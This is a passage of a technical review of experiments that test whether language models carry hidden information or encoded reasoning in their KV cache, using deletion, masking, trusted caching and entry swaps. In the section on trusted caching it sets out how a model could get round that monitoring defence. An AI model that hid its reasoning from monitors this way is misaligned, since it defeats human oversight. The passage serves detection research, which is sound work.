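The same effect occurs in the opposite operation, deleting a passage the model has already read. In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) hid two random numbers with the same label in a long text, removed the first number's cache entries and asked for the number with that label. Correct deletion should leave only the second number. Closing the gap and correcting the positions of the later entries did not work reliably, because the model had computed those entries while the first number was still in the text. Recomputing 15% of the later tokens did not fix this either. Exact removal requires recomputing everything after the deleted passage.

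Their own method trains a small add-on that fills the gap with artificial entries and leaves all later entries unchanged. On this task it matched full recomputation almost perfectly, in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. So a model can behave as if it had never seen a passage even though later cache entries still reflect it, which means its answers alone can't prove that the cache is free of the passage's influence.

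### What else changes when the context goes

**Positions.** Without A, passage B starts earlier in the sequence, so its keys carry the rotation for the wrong positions. Let $R_p$ be the rotation for position $p$. The match between a query at position $t$ and a key at position $p$ is

$$(R_t\,q)\cdot(R_p\,k)=q\cdot(R_{p-t}\,k)$$

To move a stored key by $s$ positions, the experimenter applies $R_s$, because $R_sR_p=R_{p+s}$. Values need no correction. Ikeda and colleagues store the keys unrotated and rotate them to their new positions when reusing them, which gives the same result.

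This puts the stored key in the right place, but it cannot undo the effect of the old positions on the calculation that produced the key. Peng, Tang and Jia (2026), in *Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?*, separate the two effects for the first layer. They encode each passage directly after a shared set of instructions, without the other passages that would normally stand in between. For one attention head and one token in the passage, the output changes by

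$$o^{\text{full}}-o^{\text{reuse}}=\alpha\,(o^{\text{cross}}-o^{\text{own}})+(o^{\text{own}}-o^{\text{reuse}})$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of attention that the token gave to the missing context, and $o^{\text{cross}}$ is what the head would output from that context alone. $o^{\text{own}}$ is its output from the instructions and the passage so far, at their original positions. The first term comes from the missing context and the second from the shift. An experimenter can remove the shift by keeping the original position numbers, which leaves a gap where A was. The formula applies only to the first layer, because the inputs to later layers already differ.

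**First tokens.** Models tend to attend heavily to the first few tokens of a text, almost regardless of what those tokens are. If B stands alone, its first tokens receive this attention and their cache entries change. For this reason, Peng and colleagues exclude the first 16 tokens of each passage from one of their attention measures. Starting both versions with the same short instruction should remove most of the problem.

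A sentence like "She moved there in 1962" is hard to interpret without the text before it. In the original cache, the entry for "she" may well contain the person's name, which is a legitimate use of context rather than a hidden channel.

Together these effects are large. Peng and colleagues found that, in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, entries computed without context differed from the originals by a median of 34% to 45%, dozens of times the rounding noise that Khatri measured. Almost any passage would exceed a threshold based on the variation between repeated runs. A better baseline is a cache of B computed after a context that differs from A in a single fact, such as another surname of the same length. Both caches then have the same positions, first tokens and legitimate context, and only the name differs.

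A loss of accuracy is also an unreliable sign of hidden information. Peng and colleagues tested models on questions they could answer only with the supplied passages. When every passage was encoded separately, the models failed between 19% and 100% of these questions, depending on the model and dataset. Concealed reasoning is not a plausible explanation for these failures. The size of the loss depends largely on whether the text is self-contained. In tests by Ikeda and colleagues, the score stayed at 0.42 on questions about a single research paper but fell from 0.80 to 0.50 on a set of questions that require combining several documents.

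Original entries can also work badly in new surroundings. Peng and colleagues encoded every passage in a context separately, then restored the original entries of the passage with the answer. This recovered 11 percentage points of the questions. When they also restored the passages before it, restoring the answer passage recovered 25 points. Recomputing the answer passage in its new surroundings did better than inserting the original entries in all seven settings, by 13 to 38 points, even though the recomputed entries still differed from the originals by 23% to 30%. The 65 names that never came back in the surname experiment are therefore weak evidence, because some of them may have been in the cache in a form that the model could not use in the new prompt.

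### Letting a trusted model write the cache

The other informative change is to keep the text but compute the cache with a different model. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) proposes this as a defence against encoded reasoning, called "trusted KV caching". Encoded reasoning could arise if a model rewarded for correct final answers gradually attached private meanings to ordinary words.

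The proposal uses two copies of the model. One keeps learning, and the other is frozen as it was before reward training began, on the assumption that it had no private meanings at that point. At each step, the learning model reads the newest token, attends to the frozen model's keys and values for all earlier positions, and chooses the next token. The frozen model reads the same token and stores its keys and values for use in later steps. Later positions therefore never attend to the learning model's keys and values.

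Suppose the model has been trained to use "carefully" to mean "this is probably a test". Normally it would compute this meaning at that word, store it in the cache, and read it back fifty tokens later. Under the proposal, the frozen model computes the cache entry instead, so later positions can read only the word's ordinary meaning.

The learning model can still get around this. The frozen model's entries still carry the information that the word was "carefully", so the learning model could decode the private meaning at later positions, as long as the decoding fits into the computation at one position. Schulz acknowledges this and expects it to be much harder to learn, but not impossible. The learning model could also write text that leads the frozen model to store something useful.

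That second route matters more for hidden channels than for private meanings. If the frozen model works out 47 × 38 while processing the word "work", it will still store 1,786 in the cache at that word, and the learning model may read it. Wu and Shomali's retrained models similarly recovered unstated results from a cache computed with their old weights. Trusted caching therefore limits the hidden channel to what the frozen model stores, but does not eliminate it.

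But it should keep the reward training from teaching the model to store new things for later, much like the "myopic" training of Wu, Morris and Levine. That restriction hurt performance more in larger models, so the loss may not be small for a large model trained to reason at length.

Both copies must have the same layers, attention heads and vocabulary, and the learning model's queries must keep matching the frozen model's keys. They match at the start because the two models are identical. The learning model then has to train with the frozen cache throughout, so that it adapts to that cache. The proposal is therefore a poor test of a model already trained in the normal way. If such a model did worse with its predecessor's cache, it might have lost its private meanings, or its queries might no longer match the keys.

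The main drawback is that a second model must process every token, both in training and in use, because the learning model never learns to work from its own cache. Schulz argues that generation need not slow down, because the two copies can run side by side, and that the frozen copy needs less memory in training because it isn't updated.

Schulz reports no experiment, but there is some indirect evidence that one model can use entries written by a slightly different one. In *KVEraser*, a frozen model performs well when reading entries from a modified copy of itself, although in that case the copy had learned to produce entries that suited the frozen model. Engineers face a similar problem when they try to save computation by reusing stored caches after a model changes, and Peng and colleagues cite two 2026 papers on this. Testing Schulz's proposal would require training a model under conditions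 known to produce encoded reasoning, once with its own cache and once with the frozen one, and comparing how much of the reasoning a reader can follow.

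## Blocking later tokens from reading stored positions

Blocking stops later positions from reading the results of earlier computation without changing that computation. If the answer then changes, and the block disrupted nothing else, the later positions were using something in the blocked entries. But some ways of blocking disturb the whole attention calculation. The answer can also stay the same even though it normally depends on the blocked entries, because a model often uses another source when one is blocked.

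### Masking, zeroing and replacing

To mask, an experimenter chooses which positions $t$ may no longer read which entries $j$, and sets the attention score $q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$ to minus infinity for those pairs in every head and layer. The softmax then gives the blocked entries zero weight and divides all the weight among the rest. The text stays fixed, but the model must reprocess the positions that can no longer read those entries and everything after them.

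Zeroing overwrites the stored numbers with zeros, and replacement overwrites them with entries computed from other text. To compare the methods for one head, let $o$ be its normal output, $n$ the number of blocked entries, $\beta$ their share of the attention weight and $b$ their contribution to $o$. Let $Z$ be the sum of the exponentials in the denominator of the attention formula.

| Method | Output of the head | Weights of the other entries |
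|---|---|---|
| Mask | $(o-b)/(1-\beta)$ | Grow |
| Zero the values only | $o-b$ | Stay the same |
| Zero keys and values | $(o-b)/(1-\beta+n/Z)$ | Grow or shrink |
| Replace with unrelated entries | $o-b$ rescaled, plus the contribution of the new entries | Depend on the new keys |

The formulas are exact only in the first layer under the block, since the queries change after that.

Zeroing the keys causes the most trouble. A key of zeros gives a score of 0 for every query, and the exponential of 0 is 1, so the position still takes a share of the attention. Suppose three entries have scores of 1, 0 and −2, and the experimenter zeroes the third. Its weight rises from 3.5% to 21%, and because its value is also zero, that weight contributes nothing. The two untouched entries lose almost a fifth of their influence. When someone zeroes a prompt of several hundred tokens, the term $n/Z$ can outweigh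 everything else.

Masking also increases the weight on the entries that remain. If a head gives 90% of its weight to the blocked entries, the weights on the rest grow tenfold. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, a 2026 paper on a model that controls robots, compared masking the first token with zeroing only its value. Masking disturbed the attention outputs more (an average of 5.67 compared with 2.96), but it changed the robot's final action less in all 15 starting situations. A small change in the final output therefore does not show that an intervention disturbed the attention outputs only slightly.

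Replacing cache entries with matched unrelated content keeps their number, their positions and the usual size of their keys and values. A common replacement is an average over many texts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, for attention heads, that inserting the average removes only what varies between texts, while inserting zeros also removes what all texts have in common. However, the average can still be a state the model would not normally produce. For example, averaging many "certain" and "uncertain" states does not necessarily give a state that represents "fairly certain".

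For a single token, the choice of replacement entries may hardly matter. Wu and Shomali gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, short programs with a line such as a = b + 1, and overwrote the cache entries of the variable name that this line reads. The model's accuracy was 66% before the change. It fell by 53 percentage points with entries from a matched program that names an unassigned variable, by 46 with average entries, and by 61 with zeros.

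### How long a model needs the prompt

For a whole prompt, the choice matters a lot. In *Probing the Prompt KV Cache*, Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) let a model write some tokens normally, then overwrote the prompt's entries from a chosen layer upwards and let it continue. They used either zeros or the entries of a "blank" prompt, which had the same length and chat formatting but replaced the user's message with the letter "a" repeated.

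Without intervention, Qwen3-4B solved 90 of 100 grade-school maths problems. When the cache in the top six of its 36 layers was overwritten at the start of the answer, it still solved 88% with the blank entries but only 48% with zeros. With zeros in the top nine layers, it solved 1%, and its answers broke down into loops such as "We know that and and and". Both replacements remove the user's question from those layers, so its absence cannot explain the difference. The zeros also remove the formatting and the heavily attended first tokens, but the experiment does not separate these possible causes.

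Accuracy improved when the replacement came later. With the top nine layers overwritten, it returned to 87% after 25 normal tokens for the blank entries and after about 170 for zeros. But the median solution was only 147 tokens long, so the model had already finished most of its answers by token 170, which makes that figure weak evidence of when zeros become harmless.

Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues conclude that the upper layers need only the form of the prompt, not its content. The average results fit this conclusion, but some answers did lose content. Asked for the price of a $100 dog grooming after a 30% discount, the model with blank entries in the top nine layers took off 10% and answered 90. The model also still needs the prompt, because its lower layers read it at every new token. When the researchers inserted entries from a different programming task into layer 12 and above, 15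 tokens into the answer, the model blended the two tasks. Asked to sort points by distance, it wrote a function with the right name that computed the brightness of colours, as the other task required.

Losing prompt entries in every layer is far more harmful. In *Random Attention*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested ways to save memory by discarding about three quarters of the cache during long reasoning. On a set of maths problems, Qwen3-4B scored 93.9% with its full cache, 87.4% when they discarded entries at random but kept the prompt, and 45.9% when prompt entries were as likely to be discarded as any others. In *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?* (2025), masking the question after the model had read it left some answers without written-out reasoning.

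Reasoning text survives random deletion largely because models keep restating what they still need. A hidden result has no written copies, so another test by Wang and colleagues is a better comparison for it. They stated a passcode once, long before asking for it, and after 57 rounds of random deletion the model never reproduced it.

### Values that the model stores but does not read out

Masking can also show what cache entries contain, whether or not the model uses that information. *CASE*, a 2026 paper on making written reasoning more faithful, states formally that answer tokens that cannot attend to an instruction can still depend on it through the cache entries of the reasoning tokens in between.

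Wu and Shomali built an experiment on this principle. Each text lists the contents of several boxes ("Box F has the needle."), gives an operation ("Swap the contents of Box F and Box B."), and asks what a box contains. The base model, which they call the writer, processes the text and fills the cache. Then they mask every line except the operation. The operation line names no item, but the writer computed its cache entries after reading the lines that do.

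The reader is the same network, run at the question and answer positions with a small trainable add-on. Training the reader does not change the writer's weights or the cache, so whatever the reader recovers must have come from cache entries that an ordinary model produces.

Three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters named the right item in at most 6% of cases without the add-on and in 75% to 100% with a trained one. The mask worked as intended, since the untrained models could always name one of the two boxes in the swap, but fell to about chance when the operation was also hidden.

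Practice on the task does not explain the improvement. In a control with ordinary fine-tuning, the add-on was trained on the same examples in the same order for the same number of steps, but with the item lines visible. When tested with those lines masked, these readers mostly stayed near zero and never exceeded 25%, apparently because they had learned to use the visible lines.

A version with short programs gave a similar result on 300 new examples. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 15% with the starting values hidden, ordinary fine-tuning 11% to 14%, and the readers trained with hidden values 61% to 69%. Wu and Shomali then let the readers see only a later filler line, the comment "# state saved after the swap". The readers answered only 5.5% correctly, even though the filler line's positions had been able to attend to everything the swap line could, and more. They conclude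 that the information is specific to the operation's entries. However, the readers had trained on the swap line, so a reader trained on the filler line might recover more.

The untrained model uses these entries to find which line to read, then takes the number from that line, as the transplant of a = c + 1 over a = b + 1 showed. But the entries hold a number too. In another test, the donor's last line was also a = b + 1, but b was 22, and the mask hid all four starting values. The trained readers answered 23, the donor's value of a, in about half of cases, compared with 12% for the untrained model.

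Both the address and the value are stored mainly at one token, the name of the variable that the operation reads, in layers 12 to 15 of 32. When Wu and Shomali overwrote that token's entries in those layers with a matched replacement, the untrained model's accuracy on similar programs fell from 99% to 24%. About half of its answers were the old value of `a` plus one, as if the line had read `a = a + 1`. The trained readers also got the hidden value from this token and these layers.

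A cache can hold a value that the model does not read out, even though the model uses the same entries to determine which positions it attends to. Recovering a stored value with a reader that has access only to the cache does not show that the *unmodified* model uses that value.

"Stored" may be the wrong word, because the add-on may compute the value from several clues instead of looking it up. Wu and Shomali ran no control for the add-on's capacity. The readers also generalised poorly, getting at most 17% right on values from 30 to 45 after training on values from 10 to 25. On grade-school maths with worked solutions, where the mask hid the question and the last line of the solution, a trained 1-billion-parameter model reached only 21% to 23%, compared with 2% untrained.

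On multiple-choice questions, by contrast, the model can use the cache without extra training. Wu and Shomali let Llama-3.1-8B read each question and its answer options, then masked the question. The model scored 59.9%, compared with 63.8% when nothing was hidden. When the masked question came from another subject, it scored 29.9%. The cache entries at the options therefore carried much of what the model needed from the question. The model can use this route when the question is hidden, but it may still read the question directly when it is visible.

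### Suppressing single words and sentences

In a long chain of thought, it is rarely obvious which entries to block. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, select them automatically. Their main method works on the words of the prompt:

1. Let the model write its reasoning and answer.
2. Delete one prompt word at a time and measure how much the average log-probability of that response changes.
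3. Starting with the most influential word, ask the model whether the response depends on it, and stop at the first word that it calls irrelevant.
4. Set that word's keys and values to zero in every layer, and generate a new response.

Zeroing the entry instead of deleting the word avoids shifting the positions of all later tokens. On the same grade-school maths benchmark, this raised accuracy from 72.3% to 81.2% for Qwen-3.5-4B and from 86.5% to 87.8% for Gemma-3-12B. Suppressing the most influential word regardless of the model's assessment of it cut accuracy to 44.2% for Qwen and 67.9% for Gemma, probably because that word is often a number in the problem.

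A second version also covers the generated reasoning. It splits the response at punctuation marks and, before each piece, scores every earlier word in the prompt and the reasoning. It then suppresses the most influential word that is not a number and that the model classifies as irrelevant. Accuracy on the same benchmark was 75.4% for the Qwen model and 86.9% for the Gemma model. This version can also suppress prompt words, so its gains cannot be attributed to suppressing reasoning words alone.

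The suppressed prompt words were mostly connectives, pronouns, determiners and negations. Suppressing them improved the answers, so their entries did not hold intermediate results that the model needed, even though the entry at "and" can hold anything the model computed there and could therefore act as a hidden channel. Part of the gain may not depend on which words are suppressed. When Jiang and colleagues zeroed a fixed list of common function words instead, the Qwen model reached 75.8%, although the larger Gemma-3-27B fell from 91.6% to 86.8%.

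The method can also miss influence that reached later words of the prompt before the experimenter inserted the zeros. To remove that influence too, the experimenter has to apply the block while the model reads the prompt.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) masks all attention to one sentence of a model's reasoning, keeps the text fixed, and measures how much the predicted probabilities change at every token of each later sentence. This maps which sentences depend on which. Like any block, the mask also hides the written words, so the map cannot show that a dependence runs through a hidden channel. Keeping the text fixed is still worth copying, because a model that generates freely can compensate for the block by writing different text.

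### Why an answer can survive a block

**The block comes too late in the network.** *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied trigger words that make a model change language. Zeroing the triggers' cache entries in the late layers had no effect. Extending the block to earlier layers gradually weakened the triggers' effect until layer 17. By that layer, the later position had already read the information into its residual stream, where blocking the cache cannot remove it. A block that covers only some layers can therefore completely miss a real dependence.

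Wang and colleagues inserted a line such as "Let zq = 4729" into a model's reasoning and kept the line's cache entries in only some of the eight key-value heads in each layer. The model recalled the number in 3% of cases with the best single head, 60% with two heads, and 99% with all eight. So blocking six of the eight heads could still let the model recall the number more often than not.

**Other parts of the network compensate.** *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that after researchers disabled one attention layer, another layer made up for some of the loss. For example, if a head directly adds 2 to the score of the correct answer but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.5, the rest of the network has supplied the missing 1.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this effect for single heads in a model with 1 billion parameters, over a million tokens of text.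 The network compensated for many heads, including some in the last layer, so later layers can't be the only cause. The compensation was incomplete and left a small but noticeable change in the scores. An experimenter who records only whether the answer changed would miss this, which is another reason to record log-odds.

Blocking one path can have little effect if the information takes another. In a study of models that answer questions about images, *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) stopped the last position from attending to the image in all layers. Accuracy hardly changed, because the text tokens had already picked up the necessary information from the image. Stopping the text tokens from attending to the image caused much larger drops. The filler results in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) are harder to explain. Placing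 a count before the answer raised a large Qwen model's accuracy on four-digit multiplication by about 8 points, and stopping the count from attending to the question removed only 1 of those points. Either information about the question reached the count by another path, or the count helped without it.

A model that can't read a stored result may re-derive it in its written output instead of silently at the answer position. *AbridgeKV* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of discarding cache entries while a small Qwen model solved 446 competition problems. One method, R-KV, keeps the entries it estimates to be most useful. At the larger of two cache sizes, the model scored 42.6% with R-KV, close to its 43.8% with the full cache. But 32% of its answers ran to the limit of about 32,000 tokens, compared with 3% with the full cache. *SkipKV* (2025) attributes such longer answers to the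 fragments left in the cache, which cause the model to re-derive or recheck parts of its answer repeatedly.

Some of the extra text may be aimless repetition rather than useful recomputation, and token counts alone don't show which. Either way, accuracy alone misses most of the effect. An experimenter can require an immediate answer after the block or, as in *Thought Anchors*, keep the text fixed and compare probabilities. If the model has to write freely, the experimenter should report the length of its answers along with their accuracy.

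### Blocking both routes

In the zinc example, blocking only the dots may change nothing, either because the model never used them or because it could do without them. To tell these apart, the experimenter blocks the question and then compares the results with the dots blocked and unblocked.

In the vision-language model studied in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, blocking the colon token's direct route to the "shape" token lowered performance by 0.3 percentage points on its own, but by 65 points when the researchers had already blocked the indirect route. The direct route could therefore carry the answer, but the model didn't normally need it.

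Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, applied similar reasoning to a result that the text does not state: the model's confidence in its answer. They showed Gemma 3 27B a question and its own earlier answer, followed by a line break and a request to rate that confidence. The model might compute its confidence only at the final colon, just before the rating, or it might already store an estimate at the line break, before it reads the request.

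In the main prompt, more than a hundred tokens of instructions separate the line break from the colon. Blocking all later tokens from reading the line break changed 20% of the ratings, but blocking only the colon changed no more ratings than the control, which blocked the colon from reading the token after the line break. The instructions had probably relayed the stored estimate to the colon, so blocking the colon alone could not rule out such an estimate. With a much shorter prompt, which left few tokens to act as relays, blocking only the colon changed up to 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% for the control.

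Kumaran and colleagues also stopped the colon from reading the question and the answer. This had no more effect than the control in either prompt, and they conclude that the model does not work out its confidence from scratch at the colon. That is probably right for the short prompt. In the long prompt, the same relays that hid the role of the line break could have passed on the contents of the question and answer, so the negative result is weaker evidence there. They also advise caution with negative results from blocking.

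They then tried the reverse, blocking every route and reopening only one. 70% of ratings changed when no later token could read the answer, compared with 40% when only the line break could read it. So the line break can relay a good part of the information, but other positions normally contribute as well. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before answering, replacing the state at the line break with an average had no more effect than the control. Information about confidence was spread along the model's reasoning text, especially towards the end, and these other copies probably made up for the loss.

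Blocking more routes also does more general damage, and if a block covers every position that could hold the relevant information, the model is bound to fail. In the zinc example, blocking both the question and the dots adds no evidence if the model already failed with only the question blocked. A useful control blocks about as much attention where it should not matter. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* blocked the text before the shape token from attending to the image, and 99.3% of answers stayed the same. When it blocked the shape token itself from attending to the image, only 40.4% stayed the same.

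## Swapping cache entries between matched examples

When experimenters block cache entries, they can usually predict only that the model will do worse. Swapping in entries from a matched run allows a more specific prediction, that the model will give the donor run's answer. General damage rarely produces that exact answer. Filler tokens are a good place to start because their text is the same in both runs.

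### How much filler helps

Larger models can benefit from filler without being trained to use it. In 2025 and 2026, Ryan Greenblatt reported gains in Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models. With 300 counting tokens before the answer, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that chain three facts rose from 18% to 34%. *Reading Between the Dots* recounts an earlier test, in 2023, in which Lanham and colleagues replaced the written reasoning of commercial models with dots and found no benefit. In 2024, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman got small transformers to compute on filler, but only by training them for it on tasks whose steps can run in parallel.

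*Reading Between the Dots* tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, another large open model, on four tasks. Each prompt contained five worked examples with filler, followed by a question, more filler and the label "Answer:". The model had to answer immediately.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| A recalled number plus a given one (Mozart's age at death plus 93) | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
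| Two recalled numbers (the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon) | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| A letter of a recalled name (the last letter of the capital of Haryana) | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| A chain of equations with made-up variable names | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36%, on an easier version |

With two recalled numbers, counting turned DeepSeek's answer from wrong to right on 135 of 1,500 questions. The net gain was small, so counting must also have turned many right answers wrong. Filler placed before the question did not help, which fits the mechanism, because those positions cannot attend to a question that comes later. Scrambled numbers or letters helped about ten points less than ordered ones on the first task. A Qwen model with 480 billion parameters gained four points on the letter task and nothing on addition, so size alone does not produce the effect.

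A model can also write the filler itself. Kimi K2.5, a later version trained to reason, did so in 71% of attempts when the prompt showed examples and told it not to reason in words. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 39% with 25 dots and to 46% with 25 counting tokens.

Attention weights suggest how this works. Without filler, DeepSeek's answer position gave up to 15.8% of its attention to the question, at layer 40. With filler, that share fell to 3–4%, and a hundred dots received 18%. The dots in turn attended to the question. But attention weights show only where a position attends. Testing whether the answer depends on the information there requires swapping cache entries between matched examples.

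### Transplanting the dots in DeepSeek V3

For the first task, *Reading Between the Dots* used 500 pairs of questions with the same given number but different facts. The recipient question might be Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128), and the donor question Elizabeth I's age at death plus 93 (162). The experimenters transplanted only the filler entries, in every layer.

With 100 dots, the transplant moved the donor's answer from 96th place (95% confidence interval 81 to 108) to 11th (8 to 13) and made the model output it in 13% of pairs. The effect also appeared with counting, and it grew with the length of the filler.

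The equations show that the dots carry more than a name for the model to look up later. In one example, bec is 50, cad is 2 × 50 − 21 = 79, and the question asks for 2 × 79 − 29 = 129. A matched donor has the same final step but a different value for cad. If that value is 60, a recipient that adopts it should answer 2 × 60 − 29 = 91. Across the 409 pairs mentioned earlier, swapping the cache entries raised the donor's answer from 236th to 15th place and changed 34.7% of answers, with 6.4% becoming the donor's.

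Full swaps this rare would be weak evidence by themselves, because they could all come from a few pairs in which the recipient had no firm answer, and they don't show what happened in the other 94%. The rank of the donor's answer also reflects influence too weak to change the model's final answer. For one particular number to climb more than 200 places, information identifying it has to reach the answer position, even when the model still answers the recipient's question. The one other possible explanation is that a disrupted model might favour numbers in general over words and punctuation, which would raise the donor's answer along with the rest. Tracking the rank of a third number of similar size that belongs to neither run would test this.

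About four out of five changed answers in the equations task matched neither run. Several things probably contribute:

- The recipient's question still implies that cad is 79 while the dots supply 60, and the answer position can read both. A blend of two conflicting numbers may come out as a third.
- DeepSeek V3 solves at most 61% of these problems, so many of its original answers were probably near ties that a small disturbance can flip.
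- A swap counts only if the recipient gives the *correct* answer to the donor's question. If the donor run had itself arrived at a wrong number, a perfect transplant of that number would count as matching neither. In the first task, the swap rate was 22% where the donor had been right and the recipient wrong.
- The label "Answer:" may have kept its entries from before the swap.

Because the two questions in a pair share their last step, neither task can tell an intermediate value from a finished answer.

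### Which dots carry which number

The task with two recalled numbers allows a finer test. *Reading Between the Dots* paired questions that share one element and differ in the other, and used only pairs in which the model had answered both questions correctly. With 50 dots, the filler region had 53 positions. The experimenters decoded the hidden states and marked each position where the first atomic number was the most probable number in more than 15% of examples in at least one layer. They did the same for the second atomic number, then transplanted the cache entries at the marked positions and at the remaining ones separately.

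| Entries transplanted | First number: rise of the donor's answer | First number: full swaps | Second number: rise of the donor's answer | Second number: full swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 53 positions | 70 places | 7.4% | 58 places | 2.8% |
| Positions where the number is readable (12 and 16) | 65 places | 4.4% | 49 places | 1.1% |
| All other positions (41 and 37) | 12 places | 0% | 12 places | 0.2% |

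Twelve positions account for 93% of the shift for the first number, although the effects are not additive (65 and 12 sum to more than 70). The answer depends mainly on the dots where the number can be read from the hidden states, and barely on the rest. General disruption is a less likely explanation, because swapping the other 41 positions had much less effect than swapping these 12. This control is imperfect, because the entries at the other positions may be almost identical in the two runs, in which case swapping them would disrupt almost nothing.

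The 15% cut-off was the lowest of the three the experimenters tried. The higher cut-offs included fewer positions and recovered less of the effect, so each number seems to be spread over several dots. Transplanting only the most readable dot might recover little of the effect.

### The Suffix Cache Interchange Test

Latent reasoning models produce no text between the question and the answer, but each latent step still leaves keys and values in the cache. Ding and colleagues designed the Suffix Cache Interchange Test to find the carrier, the part of the cache that changes the answer when transplanted. The test has four steps.

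1. Run donor and recipient to the same latent step and copy one part of the donor's cache into the recipient: the entries from the latent steps, the entries from the prompt, or everything. The last option gives an upper bound.
2. Repeat with keys only, values only or both, with and without the donor's current hidden state, and with several kinds of donor.
3. Let the recipient continue, and check which of a few candidate answers it gives the highest probability. Repeat the main comparisons with the model writing its answer freely. Then damage the recipient's own entries and see whether its original answer survives.
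4. Compare the results with thresholds and name a carrier, or decline to.

In the ball problem described earlier, Alice has 13 balls left. In the donor example, she has 11 red and 8 blue balls left, so swapping in the right part of the donor's cache should change the answer to 19. The goal is to find which part that is.

A switch to 19 could have several causes, and different donors help to separate them. Some donors reach 19 with other numbers, which tests whether the transplant carries a finished answer. Others keep the 11 red balls but change the number of blue ones, which tests whether the recipient can take the 11 and add its own 8. In a GPT-2 model trained with CODI, a method that compresses written reasoning into latent steps, fully matched donors made 19 the winner in 99% to 100% of cases. Donors with the same answer did so in 40% to 45% of cases, and donors with the same red count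 in 10% to 18%. The entries therefore transfer the result reliably only as a set that fits the recipient's whole problem.

The descriptions of another control, the "partial-variable" donor, are hard to reconcile. In one, the donor breaks the computation, but in another it keeps both the 11 and the 8 and changes only how many red balls Alice started with and gave away. The answer would then still be 19, so the donor's near-total failure to transfer would be puzzling.

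The damage test, called matched corruption, overwrites part of the recipient's cache with entries from a randomly chosen problem that has the same wording and similar numbers. It may understate the damage because entries from another arithmetic problem preserve some of the same structure.

Ding and colleagues set three thresholds:

- **0.80:** the model must solve at least this share of the unmodified problems, and transplanting the carrier must make the donor's answer win at least this often.
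- **0.25:** the main competing part of the cache may succeed at most this often. With four candidates, guessing would succeed about as often.
- **0.50:** to call the carrier necessary, matched corruption must lower the survival of the recipient's own answer by at least this much, without comparable damage from corrupting other parts.

These are conventions rather than estimates. Varying them changed none of the 12 verdicts on larger models, because almost every rate was close to 0 or 1. But limiting the choice to a few candidates can make a transplant look more successful than it is, because a disrupted model will sometimes pick the predicted answer from a short list. In the CODI model, random donors made the target answer win in 42% to 58% of cases, but the model gave that answer in only 2% to 5% when it wrote freely from the same altered states. With matched donors, the freely written answers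 agreed with the prediction 97% to 100% of the time, so that result doesn't depend on the short list.

### Moving values without their keys

In the CODI model, transferring the donor's answer depended on swapping the values. On the ball problems, at the last of six latent steps, swapping only the values always produced the donor's answer, as did swapping both keys and values, while swapping only the keys never did. One step earlier, swapping only the values succeeded in 75% of cases and swapping both in only 58%, so adding the donor's keys made the swap less effective at that step.

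Swapping only the key or only the value creates a cache entry that never occurs in a normal run, where the network computes both at each position from the same residual stream. After a value-only swap, the key comes from the recipient's state and the value from the donor's. Swapping whole entries also creates a combination that no text would produce, because the donor's latent steps now follow the recipient's question, but the key and value within each entry still match.

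For one attention head and a fixed query, let $\alpha^R_j$ and $\alpha^D_j$ be the attention weights before and after the donor's keys go in, and let $v^R_j$ and $v^D_j$ be the corresponding values. The full swap changes the head's output by

$$\sum_j(\alpha^D_j-\alpha^R_j)\,v^R_j+\sum_j\alpha^R_j\,(v^D_j-v^R_j)+\sum_j(\alpha^D_j-\alpha^R_j)(v^D_j-v^R_j)$$

Swapping the keys alone produces only the first sum, and swapping the values alone produces only the second. The third sum appears only when both are swapped, so the effects of the two separate swaps may not add up to the effect of swapping both. They did add up in Huang and Liu's experiment with the numbers 17 and 15.

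The formula also shows why a failed key-only swap is weak evidence about whether the model needs its keys. Two problems with the same wording probably produce similar keys. If $\alpha^D_j$ is close to $\alpha^R_j$, the first sum is close to zero however much the model relies on attending to the right positions. Ding and colleagues likewise conclude only that a successful value-only swap shows the donor's values are enough when the recipient's keys do the routing, and that a failed key-only swap shows the keys alone are not enough.

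### From latent steps to the prompt

Ding and colleagues further narrowed down where the CODI model stores the information among GPT-2's twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11. When they also swapped in the donor's current hidden state, swapping the values in layers 8 and 9 at the last latent step changed the answer in 88% to 91% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for layers 10 and 11 and less than 1% for layers 0 to 7. The information is spread over several steps, since swapping only the last latent position changed the answer in 20% of cases, while swapping the last three together changed it in 98% or more.

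Matched corruption led to the same conclusion. When the values in layers 8 to 11 were corrupted, the model still gave the recipient's own answer in 21% of cases. Corrupting the values in earlier layers, or the keys in any layer, never changed the top-ranked answer. This model therefore meets every threshold. A second GPT-2 model, trained with a related method, responded to transplants in much the same way, but it kept its answer after corruption in 61% of cases, so it missed the 0.50 threshold.

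The finding did not replicate in new copies of the CODI model. Ding and colleagues trained three, which preferred the right answer on 94% to 99% of problems, but swapping the values in layers 8 and 9 changed the answer in only 5% to 14% of cases. The table shows how often transplanting each part of the cache made the model prefer the donor's answer, both for these copies and for larger models that also reason in latent steps.

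| Model | Latent-step entries | Prompt entries | Whole cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| New GPT-2 copy A | 37% | 20% | 87% |
| New GPT-2 copy B | 21% | 43% | 87% |
| New GPT-2 copy C | 43% | 14% | 91% |
| 1 billion parameters, arithmetic | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 8 billion parameters, arithmetic | 0% | 100% | 100% |

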